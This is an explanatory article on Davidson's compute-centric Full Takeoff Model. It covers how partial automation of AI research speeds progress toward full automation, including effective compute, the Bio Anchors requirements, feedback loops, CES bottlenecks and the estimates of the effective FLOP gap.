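# How AI that automates part of AI research brings forward full automation in compute-centric forecasts

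## What the compute-centric model forecasts

Compute-centric forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability from the amount of computation available to train it. Training adjusts an AI system on large amounts of data until it performs well. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Systems trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, so a forecaster can estimate how much computation a certain ability would take and then the year when some developer could afford that much.

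The Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson published in June 2023 while working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is one of the most detailed compute-centric forecasts. It simulates the growth of AI training, of research on chips and algorithms, and of the world economy to forecast the year in which AI could do all of the economy's cognitive work. Some years before that date, AI in the simulation can already do part of the work, including some of the research that improves chips and algorithms. This creates a loop called the research feedback, in which the research makes AI more capable and more capable AI can do a larger share of the research.

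### Effective compute

A developer who wants a more capable system can spend more money, buy chips that perform more operations per dollar, or use algorithms that learn more from each operation. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, multiplies the three into one quantity:

effective compute = efficiency of the algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

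The first factor is the efficiency of algorithms relative to those of 2020. If today's algorithms can train the same system with half the FLOP, their efficiency is 2.

At the prices in Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, one dollar rented an A100, a chip widely used for AI, for an hour. The chip performed about 1e14 FLOP per second (a 1 followed by 14 zeros), so a dollar bought about 3.6e17 FLOP, and a $100 million training run would use about 3.6e25. If the developer's algorithms are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, the run amounts to 3.6e26 FLOP of effective compute, which would cost $1 billion with 2020 algorithms.

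The model treats every kind of algorithmic progress as a multiplier on physical computation. This is a strong simplification because it excludes discoveries that let AI do something no amount of training with 2020 methods could have achieved. Davidson therefore describes a future in which developers improve and scale up existing methods. The model also has no separate inputs for data and training environments, so it could not directly represent a delay caused by a shortage of good data.

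### Bio Anchors and the training requirement

The forecast assumes that some amount of effective compute is enough for full automation. This assumption comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She split the problem into how much computation the training would take with 2020 architectures and algorithms, and when that much computation would become affordable.

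Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for ways to count the computation that went into producing it. She developed six hypotheses, or anchors, and gave each a probability. Three assume a neural network with somewhat more processing power than the brain. They differ in "horizon length", which is roughly how long the system must work on a task before its trainers can tell whether a change to the system helped. The table combines Cotra's probabilities with the approximate medians in *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

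| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Neural network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 1e32 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Neural network, feedback within hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
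| Long horizon | Neural network, feedback after weeks to decades | 1e37 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The estimates span thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the weights are judgements. Cotra set the probability below 1e23 FLOP to about zero and reduced it between 1e23 and 1e27. Her reason was that AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 1e23 FLOP and roughly $1 million to train, and if a run of that size could have produced transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. She thought one could defend a 25% chance that even the evolution anchor is too low, but did not see how anyone would defend 50%.

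Cotra's median for transformative AI was about 1e35 FLOP. The *Takeoff speeds report* raises this by one order of magnitude, to 1e36, because Davidson's target is more demanding: the AI must be able to do all cognitive tasks. This figure, the training requirement, is the amount of computation with which experts in 2020 could have trained such an AI, given two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. It was more than 300 billion times as large as the largest publicly known run in mid-2022, which used about 3e24 FLOP.

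The 1e36 figure now looks high to some users of the model. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later re-estimate, starts from what AI could do in 2024 instead of from biology. It assumes that the best systems of that year, with about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and extrapolates from there to a requirement of about 2e32 FLOP. It also raises the growth of effective compute from about 2.5 times a year to about 12 times a year, based on newer data from Epoch AI. The 2.5% is less well supported than the growth rate, and the update acknowledges that it is hard to ground empirically. Both changes make the forecast dates earlier, so the dates published in 2023 are best read as dependent on the inputs used that year.

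### What Bio Anchors left out

Cotra estimated affordability by extending trends. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, her best-guess projection has spending on the largest training run, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each doubling about every two and a half years at first. Together, they multiply effective compute by about 2.3 a year. Once spending reaches 1% of US GDP, it grows only as fast as the economy, and effective compute then grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year. The resulting median date for transformative AI was 2052.

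The model sets these rates in advance. Chips improve on the same schedule whether the world spends $70 billion a year on semiconductor research or ten times that, and an AI system that can do half of a chip designer's job has no effect on chip design. Davidson describes two major changes to this model.

The Full Takeoff Model takes its equations for research from the economics of growth. In these equations, technology improves as research accumulates, and each further improvement tends to require more research. Chips and algorithms therefore improve faster if investment in research speeds up, and Davidson expects it to speed up a great deal as AI becomes more useful.

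The second change is that AI does some of the work before it can do all of it. At each step of the simulation, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and looks up what share of tasks AI can perform at that level. AI then takes over those tasks in producing goods and services, hardware research and software research, and people move to the remaining tasks. How early this begins depends on the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform 100% of tasks than AI that can perform 20%.

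### What counts as full automation

Davidson measures AI's part of the work as a share of cognitive tasks. The *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any piece of work that the human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. Office work consists almost entirely of cognitive tasks, but manual jobs include them too. When a plumber looks at a leak and decides what to do next, those are cognitive tasks, and only the physical work on the pipe isn't. Each task's weight is its share of what people earned from cognitive tasks in 2020. If 3% of those earnings came from writing software, then software counts for 3%, however much of it AI produces later.

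Full automation is the point at which AI could *readily* do 100% of these tasks and there is enough computing power to run the copies that would replace everyone now doing them. AI can readily do a task if it would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their work so that AI can take over the task, and if they could finish those changes within one year by making them a priority. For example, a system that could handle insurance claims only after a five-year reorganisation of the insurer does not qualify.

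The condition on copies is about quantity. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has automated email only when it could write more than a billion a day of equal quality. Davidson uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that need only meet the condition on ability, so AGI can in principle arrive before full automation. If the training requirement is 1e36 FLOP, the distinction hardly matters, because by Davidson's calculation a world able to do that training run could also run about ten trillion copies of the resulting AI. The distinction matters more if the requirement is low, because developers could then train a fully capable system while computing power was still scarce.

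The definition describes what AI could do, which may be well ahead of what organisations use it for, because regulation, caution and habit can all delay deployment. Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to being able to automate all of them. He guessed that actual use would take about ten years to rise from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, if developers succeed in aligning AI with human aims. Human office work could therefore continue after the year in which full automation is forecast.

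Deployment matters for the research feedback because an AI system speeds up research only if researchers use it. The model assumes that AI does a research task as soon as it readily can and there is enough computing power. Davidson defends this assumption by arguing that AI laboratories face few regulations on their internal work and have strong reasons to adopt their own tools. The assumption seems fair for software research but less secure for chip manufacturing, where new designs may need new or upgraded factories, although the model does include a separate delay for that step.

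### Wake-up

In the model, investment grows faster after "wake-up", Davidson's term for the point when governments, investors and large companies recognise what advanced AI could be worth and start to spend accordingly. In the best-guess settings, wake-up comes when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. About half of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion is paid to workers, so 6% corresponds to some $3 trillion a year. In 2023 Davidson estimated that AI could readily automate under 1% of cognitive tasks.

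After wake-up, the people and equipment in hardware research grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the number of people in software research grows by 25% instead of 20%. The largest change is in training, where the fraction of the world's AI chips used for the largest run triples every year until it reaches a ceiling. Spending on chips worldwide doubles about every three years. Davidson based the spending figure on the revenue growth of the chipmaker TSMC, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and how quickly countries expanded munitions production in the Second World War. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls such numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

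Wake-up, in which people put more money and staff into AI, is easy to confuse with the research feedback, in which AI does the research itself, because AI's growing usefulness triggers both. The difference between a simulation that includes both and one that keeps wake-up but switches off the research feedback is what AI's own work adds.

### One run or ten thousand

Davidson designed the model and credits Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas. Jaime Sevilla, Eduardo Infante Roldán and colleagues at Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. They also built a website, described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, with a "playground" where visitors can enter their own input values and see the results in graphs and tables.

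The playground performs single runs, in which each input has one value and the simulation produces one possible future with one date of full automation. The best-guess run sets every input to Davidson's best guess. Single runs are good for seeing what an input does, because a user can change one number and leave the rest alone, but they cannot give a probability. For example, the best-guess run reaches full automation in the 2040s, but a reader can't tell from this whether the chance of full automation by 2036 is 2% or 40%.

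To estimate the probability of full automation by a given year, Davidson ran 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations with randomly drawn inputs and calculated the share that had reached full automation by then. For most inputs, half of the draws fall between a conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and an aggressive value. Some inputs are correlated, so simulations with fast growth in spending on software research tend to have fast growth in spending on hardware research as well. Davidson took the training requirement from Cotra's distribution, but raised it by one order of magnitude and reduced from 10% to 4% the chance that even the evolution anchor is too low. He replaced draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, or more than 5% of research and development, with new ones.

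In this Monte Carlo run, 20% of the simulations reach full automation by late 2032 and half by 2043, so 2036 falls between the 20th percentile and the median. These percentages reflect Davidson's uncertainty about the model's inputs but not about its structure, which is the same in every draw. They also change from version to version, and Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median of 2045.

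Davidson compares the 2043 median with 2053 for Bio Anchors. The ten-year gap can't be attributed to the research feedback alone, because the Full Takeoff Model also allows for more spending on the largest training run and for making up for a smaller run by giving the trained AI more computation when it runs. Isolating the feedback's effect requires knowing how much of the model's probability of full automation by 2036 depends on AI doing part of the research, and what dates the model gives if that contribution is weaker or absent.

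## How partial automation speeds up research in the model

The Full Takeoff Model simulates the future in time steps. In each step, people and AI do some research, and the next step starts with the better algorithms and chips that result.

### One time step

Davidson describes the order of the calculation, which is roughly as follows:

1. The model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run.
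2. It looks up the share of tasks that AI can perform at that level. In the best-guess settings, 1e32 FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 1e36 for all of them.
3. It checks whether there is enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. If so, AI takes them over and people move to the remaining tasks.
4. It divides people, equipment and computing power between ordinary production, hardware research and software research, and calculates the output of each.
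5. Research output improves chips and algorithms, economic output determines how much money is available for chips, and the next step begins with a larger training run.

Step 4 uses three production functions, which are formulas that calculate output from inputs. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* calls them the core of the model. Their results determine the equipment, computing power and level of automation for the next step, while the number of workers and the economy's general productivity grow at rates fixed in advance.

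The check in step 3 rarely delays automation, because the world's chips could run far more copies of the AI than there are researchers to replace. The *Takeoff speeds report*'s central estimate is that, with 2020 algorithms, AI that can do any cognitive task needs 1e17 FLOP per second to do one person's work, and AI for the easiest 20% of tasks needs 1e15. The model also treats AI as 60 times as productive in research as these figures imply: a factor of ten for faster thinking, three for working without sleep or leisure, and two for better motivation.

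### The loops through software, hardware and output

Suppose a researcher finds an algorithm that is twice as efficient. The same chips now provide twice as much effective compute, and a developer can use it in two ways. One is to train a more capable system, which can do research tasks that earlier AI could not. The other is to run more copies of existing systems on the tasks that AI already does. The *Takeoff speeds report* treats these as separate feedback loops:

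- More tasks: better algorithms → more effective compute in the largest training run → AI does more of the research tasks → more research → better algorithms.
- More copies: better algorithms → more AI systems running → more work on each automated task → more research → better algorithms.

The more-copies loop doesn't need a new training run, but it doesn't help with the tasks that AI can't do. People do those tasks until the more-tasks loop automates them.

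Hardware research has the same two loops, with cheaper computation in place of better algorithms, but they work more slowly. A better algorithm can run immediately on every chip in the world, while a better chip design helps only after factories have made the chips. The model therefore adds each year's production to the existing stock of chips. Hardware researchers also need laboratories and test equipment, which AI software can't replace. Davidson's best guess is that these account for 30% of the input to hardware research.

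In the output loop, AI that does part of the work of producing goods and services raises GDP, which increases spending on chips, and more chips allow larger training runs and more copies of the AI. In the model, the growth rate of chip spending rises by as many percentage points as GDP growth. If AI raises GDP growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster.

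This probably understates the loop, as the report acknowledges, because companies would use AI to build chip factories before most other things. The model also leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, such as medicine or energy, which would raise GDP further.

### Why wake-up is separate

Wake-up also makes training runs larger and research faster, but people supply the extra input. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a plain-language blog post about the model, begins its account with demonstrations that make AI look exciting and persuade investors to put in more money. Davidson isolates the effect of human investment by asking how fast AI would progress if developers used it only for demonstrations.

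The effects of human investment and automation multiply. If investors double the staff and equipment in hardware research, and AI doubles what a given staff can do, research input rises fourfold. Wake-up also strengthens the more-copies loop directly, because the model then assigns a quickly rising share of the world's computing power to AI that does research. For software research, the share rises to about 10% according to the *Takeoff speeds report* and about 20% according to the summary. A simulation without the research feedback has to leave out the work of these AI systems.

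### Combining people and AI

The model calculates how much research people and AI do together by treating research as a collection of tasks, such as writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting results. Economists use task-based models to study automation in general. In Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, either workers or machines can do each task, the tasks complement one another, and automation gradually spreads through the production of both goods and ideas.

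The simplest version in the *Takeoff speeds report* multiplies the tasks together. Suppose there are N equally important tasks. Research input is then the product of the work done on each task, with each factor raised to the power 1/N. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks and people divide their time evenly among the rest, the product simplifies, apart from a constant, to

I = L^(1−f) · C^f

Here I is the research input per year, L is the number of human researchers, and C is the effective compute used to run AI on research tasks. If f is 0, then I = L and people do all the research. If f is 1, then I = C and research input grows in proportion to effective compute.

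Between these extremes, the benefit of extra computing power depends heavily on f. If C rises sixteenfold while the number of researchers stays the same, research input rises twofold at f = 0.25, fourfold at f = 0.5, eightfold at f = 0.75, and the full sixteenfold only at f = 1.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and gives the growth rate:

g(I) = (1−f) · g(L) + f · g(C)

The growth rate of research input is thus a weighted average of the growth rates of human researchers and computing power, and automation shifts weight from people to computing power. Computing power grows much faster, so research speeds up as f rises. The equation holds f fixed at a given moment, so it leaves out the additional boost to research input when AI takes over another task and does more of it than people did.

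### When AI overtakes human investment

In the best-guess settings, human input to software research grows by 25% a year after wake-up. The report uses a round figure of 100% a year for the growth of effective compute. These are continuous growth rates, so 100% means effective compute multiplies by about 2.7 in a year. The table shows the formula's results at different levels of automation.

| Share of research tasks done by AI | Growth from people | Growth from AI | Growth of research input |
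|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 22.5% | 10% | 32.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 25% | 18.75% | 25% | 43.75% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 75% | 6.25% | 75% | 81.25% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the crossover at f ≈ 0.25. At that point AI contributes 0.25 × 100% = 25% growth, as much as rising human input would if people still did all the tasks. But people then do only three quarters of the tasks, so they contribute less than 25%. The two actual contributions are equal at f = 0.2. In a footnote, the report allows for this and for the bottlenecks described below, which raise the crossover, and suggests that about 0.35 is more realistic.

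AI speeds up research well before the crossover. When it does 10% of the tasks, research input grows by 32.5% a year instead of 25%. The crossover is also a demanding threshold, because it compares AI's contribution with all growth in human input. Most of that growth would happen without wake-up, which adds only five percentage points.

For hardware research, the report raises both L and C to a lower power because 30% of the input comes from equipment. AI's contribution is then 0.7 × f × 100%, and human input grows by 17% a year, so the crossover again falls at about 25%. The match with software is a coincidence. Equipment reduces AI's contribution, but human input also grows more slowly in hardware than in software, so it is easier for AI's contribution to overtake.

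Equipment and other capital account for half of output in the economy as a whole, so AI adds 0.5 × f × 100% to the growth of chip spending, compared with 22% from human investment. AI's contribution exceeds the human contribution only at about 45% automation, so the output loop is the last to become important.

### Bottlenecks from the tasks that people still do

The simple formula unrealistically assumes that enough AI can make up for any shortage of people. At f = 0.5, a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power raises research input a hundredfold, although half of the tasks are still done by the same number of researchers. In practice, if AI could write unlimited code but people still had to choose the experiments, the code would soon pile up unused.

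The full model therefore uses a more general formula, known as a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

I = [average over all tasks of (work on the task)^rho]^(1/rho)

The substitution parameter rho sets how far plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. As rho approaches 0, the formula becomes the simple one above. The more negative rho is, the more the scarce tasks limit the total. Davidson uses −0.5 as a best guess.

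The gain from automating a share x of the tasks then has a lower and an upper limit. Before automation, people spread their work evenly and research input is L. Afterwards, they concentrate on the remaining share, 1−x, and do L/(1−x) on each task. If AI does just as much on each of its own tasks, total research input is also L/(1−x), so automation has multiplied it by

1/(1−x)

This is the lower limit, because the model lets AI take over a task only when it can at least match what people were doing. For the upper limit, suppose there is unlimited AI work on the automated tasks. Since rho is negative, a huge number raised to the power rho is almost zero, and the automated tasks drop out of the average. What remains is

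[(1−x) · (L/(1−x))^rho]^(1/rho) = L/(1−x)^(1+1/(−rho))

With rho = −0.5, the exponent is 1 + 2 = 3, so automation can multiply research input by at most 1/(1−x)^3.

| Share of tasks automated | AI only matches people's work per task | Unlimited AI work on automated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The last quarter of the tasks therefore matters a lot. Even with unlimited copies of AI, a research group that has automated half its work can do at most eight times as much, because people still have to do the other half.

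The number of AI copies determines where research input falls between the limits. When AI does half of the tasks and four times as much work on each as people do on theirs, research input is 3.6 times as high as before automation. With a hundred times as much work per task, it is 6.6 times as high, not far below the maximum of 8. The more-copies loop therefore gives large gains at first, then smaller ones as research input approaches the maximum, which only the more-tasks loop can raise.

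Even after full automation, output is still limited by inputs other than people and AI, such as equipment. Davidson guesses that unlimited copies of an AI that could do all cognitive tasks, with no additional equipment, would raise GDP about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the corresponding limit is the physical compute needed to run experiments. Better algorithms let a chip do more with each operation, but they don't ease this limit in the model, which depends only on the number of operations.

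### How research becomes progress

The production function gives the amount of research done in a year, not how much better algorithms or chips become. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* distinguishes the CES function, which combines one period's inputs into that period's output, from the separate equation needed to describe how ideas build up over time and make later research more productive. Even if more AI labour adds little to research in any one year, the improvements can accumulate.

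In the Full Takeoff Model, the link is the returns to research, r. Each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, the technology doubles r times. Equivalently,

growth of technology = r × growth of cumulative research

The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates r from historical data. FLOP per dollar of graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, grew by 28% a year between 2006 and 2022, while cumulative spending on semiconductor research grew by about 5.4%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 5.2 for hardware. For software, the report divides 52% annual growth in the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms by 20% growth in research spending and gets about 2.5. It then halves this to 1.25, on the view that researchers make slower progress on a goal nobody has reached than on an established benchmark.

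Ideas can become harder to find even when r is positive. At r = 1.25, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 1.7 times as much research as the one before. At r = 5.2, each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes about 1.14 times as much. The model also reduces r steadily as technology approaches its physical limits. If hardware has six orders of magnitude left to improve and r is 2, r falls to 1 after three of them.

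Because progress depends on cumulative research, a single increase in yearly research input speeds it up only temporarily. Suppose researchers have done 5 units of software research and add 1 unit a year. Cumulative research is growing by 20% a year, and with r = 1.25, algorithmic efficiency is growing by 25%. If AI then doubles the yearly input to 2 units, cumulative research starts to grow by 40% a year and efficiency by 50%. If the input stays at 2 units, cumulative research reaches 10 units after two and a half years. Adding 2 units a year is then only 20% growth, so efficiency again improves by 25% a year.

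The multipliers for 20%, 50% and 75% automation are therefore short-term effects on a year's research. According to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's web version of Davidson's summary, they are roughly right if the effective FLOP gap is very narrow but overestimate progress, perhaps significantly, if it is wide, because diminishing returns then have time to build up. Progress can keep accelerating only if research input keeps rising, which the feedback loops make possible by automating more tasks and running more copies of the AI.

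The model also includes a loss called "stepping on toes". Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so ten people achieve more in ten years than a hundred people in one. The model raises each year's research input to a power lambda, below 1, before adding it to the total. This lengthens the delay between a sudden rise in research and the resulting progress, which weakens the effect of a rapid burst of automation.

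### Why r > 1 matters more after full automation

Once AI does all software research, better algorithms directly increase the research input available to improve them further. Setting aside the limits from experiments, research input is proportional to the effective compute that runs AI researchers. If the number of chips is fixed, research input is proportional to the efficiency of the algorithms.

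Each doubling of cumulative research then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. A doubling multiplies efficiency, and with it the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, by 2^r. The next doubling takes twice as much work. At r = 1.25, 2.4 times as many AI researchers do that work, so it takes about 84% as long as the previous doubling. At r = 0.8, 1.7 times as many do it, so it takes about 15% longer.

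The *Takeoff speeds report* calls the accelerating case a software singularity and the slowing case a software fizzle. In a singularity, efficiency reaches infinity in finite time according to the equations, but in reality r would fall as algorithms approached their limits, and the acceleration would end.

Before full automation, software progress can accelerate on its own only if r·f exceeds 1, which is a stricter condition than r > 1. In the simple formula, C has the exponent f, so each doubling of cumulative research multiplies research input by only 2^(r·f) if the number of people and chips stays fixed. At r = 1.25, AI would have to do more than 80% of the research to meet this condition. At 50% automation, r would have to be above 2.

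Bottlenecks make the condition even stricter. If rho is negative and the share of automated tasks stays fixed, research input has a ceiling, so no value of r can sustain the acceleration.

During partial automation, progress in the model speeds up mainly because people, chips and training budgets increase and AI takes over more tasks. A higher r makes all of these more productive, but there is no abrupt change at r = 1. If cumulative research grows by 40% a year, algorithms improve by 50% a year at r = 1.25 and by 32% at r = 0.8. Whether r exceeds 1 can affect the date of full automation near the end, because the model makes research tasks somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI may do all the research for a short time before it can do everything else.

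After that point, the number of AI researchers may matter as much as whether r is above 1. The report estimates that doubling software efficiency could take 4 million researcher-years by the time AI can do all cognitive tasks, compared with about 40,000 today. If developers trained this AI with 1e32 FLOP and used a tenth of the same computing power for software research, they could run 100 million AI researchers. Dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million researchers gives about two weeks for the first doubling, though the report puts it at about a month. This calculation ignores delays from experiments, but it shows that software could improve very quickly at first even if r were below 1.

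Open Philanthropy's version of the summary gives about a 65% chance that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would start a temporary software singularity. Eth and Davidson (2025) later argued from empirical evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. For hardware, the equivalent condition is 0.7r > 1, where the 0.7 allows for equipment. With r = 5.2, 0.7r is about 3.6, so hardware easily meets the condition, but the time needed to manufacture chips would slow its acceleration.

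### How a small speed-up shortens the whole crossing

AI that does 20% of research tasks may raise research input by only a quarter. Yet in Davidson's simulations, automation makes AI progress about 2.5 times as fast from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The speed-up grows as AI advances, and a toy calculation in a footnote to Open Philanthropy's version of the summary shows how much this growth matters.

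Let u be the remaining distance to full automation, which falls from 1 to 0. Without AI's help, developers move at a constant speed of 1 and take one unit of time to cover the distance. With AI's help, their speed is 1/u, so it rises from 1 at the start to 1.25 a fifth of the way through and 2 at the halfway point, then increases sharply. If u is also the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, this speed equals the lower limit 1/(1−x) from the production function.

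At a speed of 1/u, a small step du takes u · du of time. The whole crossing therefore takes

∫ u du from 0 to 1 = 1/2

so the help halves the total time, although it is barely noticeable at the start. Most of the saving comes late. Developers cover the first half of the distance in 0.375 units of time instead of 0.5, and the second half in 0.125 instead of 0.5.

With rho = −0.5, the upper limit corresponds to a speed of 1/u^3. The integral of u^3 from 0 to 1 is 1/4, so the crossing is four times as fast. Between the two limits, a speed-up that starts from nothing makes the whole crossing two to four times as fast.

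Davidson's simulations measure only the period from 20% automation onwards, which starts at u = 0.8 in the toy calculation. This period takes 0.8 units of time without help from AI, and 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units at a speed of 1/u. The ratio is 2.5, which matches the overall figure from the simulations. With the upper limit, the ratio would be 7.8.

The exact match is partly luck, because the toy calculation leaves out diminishing returns, the delay in making chips and the growth of human investment, and the simulated ratio varies a good deal. An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* compares five scenarios, which differ in how soon full automation comes (short, medium or long) and in whether the inputs are best guesses or values that favour a faster or slower transition.

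| Scenario | Years from 20% to 100%, with automation | Years without its speed-up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| Medium, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| Long, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 4.1 |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Medium, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

These figures are for tasks in the general economy. For tasks in AI research, the ratios range from 1.5 to 3.2, so 2.5 is a rough middle value. The aggressive scenario probably gains little because developers can cross a small effective FLOP gap in months by using more of the world's existing chips for one training run, which leaves AI little time to contribute to research.

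The factor of 2.5 also doesn't apply to the entire wait for full automation. In the toy calculation, the first fifth of the distance takes 0.18 units of time with AI's help and 0.2 without it, a saving of only 10%.

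## How much automation comes before full automation

The research feedback operates only while AI does part of the research, so its effect on the forecast depends on how early partial automation begins. In the Full Takeoff Model, the effective FLOP gap mostly determines how early that is.

### What the gap measures

The *Takeoff speeds report* explains the gap with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human tasks form a landscape and AI's abilities are a rising flood. In Davidson's version, each task's area represents its economic value in 2020, and its height represents the effective compute needed to train AI that can do it. The gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering 20% of the land to covering all of it. It is narrow if most of the land lies at about the same height, but high peaks widen it.

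The time needed to cross the gap is its size divided by how fast the largest training run grows. Davidson estimates that, after wake-up and without any help from AI, developers would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in about eight years and a gap of two in two to three years. In both cases they can cover roughly one order of magnitude by using a larger share of the world's chips for the largest run, which is a larger fraction of the narrower gap.

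The starting point of 20% is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought that a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could account for 5%, and that at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. AI also starts to help with research before it can do 20% of all cognitive tasks. Davidson guessed how far research automation will have gone by the time AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in the wider economy in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a blog post about the model. His conservative guess was 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, which would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. His somewhat aggressive guess was 40%, which would make it about 1.8 times as fast. He put a 15% chance on an effect smaller than the conservative guess and a 30% chance on one larger than the aggressive guess.

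### The evidence for four orders of magnitude

Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. When he wrote, no AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, so nobody could measure the gap directly. He instead combined several kinds of indirect evidence.

Some of the evidence only sets upper limits on the gap between the training compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them. If full automation requires 1e36 FLOP and the largest training run at the time used about 3e24, the gap is at most about twelve orders of magnitude. Davidson also doubted that a run 300 times as large, about 1e27 FLOP, would be enough for 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to nine. A rough extrapolation lowers it further. AI's economic value had been doubling about every two years, and training runs had grown about tenfold over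 each doubling. If AI could already do 1% of tasks, it would need more than 3e28 FLOP to reach 20%, and the gap would be less than 7.5 orders of magnitude.

**Scaling of language models.** GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson compared their abilities and guessed that going from 20% of language tasks to all of them would take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. The estimate drops to four if developers use compute more efficiently than they did for GPT-3. In the board game Go, going from an intermediate amateur to the best player in the world takes only four to nine doublings of training compute, or one to three orders of magnitude.

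These comparisons stay within one kind of task, but some kinds are much easier for AI than others. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a range of language tests and found that passing 90% on the hardest test would take four to five orders of magnitude more training computation than on the easiest. Davidson subtracts one or two orders of magnitude for more efficient training and adds two because jobs vary more than language tests, which gives about five. The gap may be wider if some jobs need AI trained by trial and error. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system, is about as large as the first GPT model, but its training took 20,000 times as much computation.

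*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* suggests that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise automate 20% of today's cognitive tasks long before it can do all of them.

Comparisons between brains suggest a smaller gap. Human brains have about three times the processing power of chimpanzee brains, and perhaps another factor of three from better "software". If this difference is enough to go from performing less than 20% of tasks to performing all of them, the gap is one or two orders of magnitude. Davidson also considered a comparison with rats, which would give four to six orders of magnitude, but found the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

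Davidson also used studies of brain size and IQ in people, which imply that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 increases of 10%, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. An AI model ten times as large needs about a hundred times as much training compute, because it also has to learn from more data, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. The calculation extends a correlation among ordinary people far beyond the observed range, and Davidson describes this as extrapolating "heroically".

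Suppose AI can learn the easiest 20% of tasks from feedback after ten seconds, but some of the others require feedback after a month. Each training example for those tasks then takes about 100,000 times as much computation, so the gap in training compute is at least five orders of magnitude. Davidson gave this argument little weight because it isn't clear that the length of this delay, called the horizon length, is a useful concept, or that it would differ so much between the two systems. He gave it more weight when assuming high training requirements, which are easier to explain if AI has to learn from long tasks.

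The tasks in a job are connected, so it can be hard to hand only some of them to AI. For example, an AI system might write good presentations from a plan, but someone would first have to write the plan in a suitable format. Davidson illustrates the effect with 100 small tasks, of which every job needs 90. If employers can't use AI in a job until it can do 80 of the 90, they will start to automate most jobs only shortly before AI can do them completely, which makes the gap smaller. The definition of "readily" strengthens the effect because it allows organisations only a year to rearrange their work.

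The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each consideration a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Implied gap in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | Upper limit | 5 |
| Abilities of existing AI | Upper limit | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | More than 3, probably about 5 | 4 |
| Scaling within one kind of task | More than 4, probably about 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | About 3 | 2 |
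| Human brains and IQ | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Training on long tasks | More than 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

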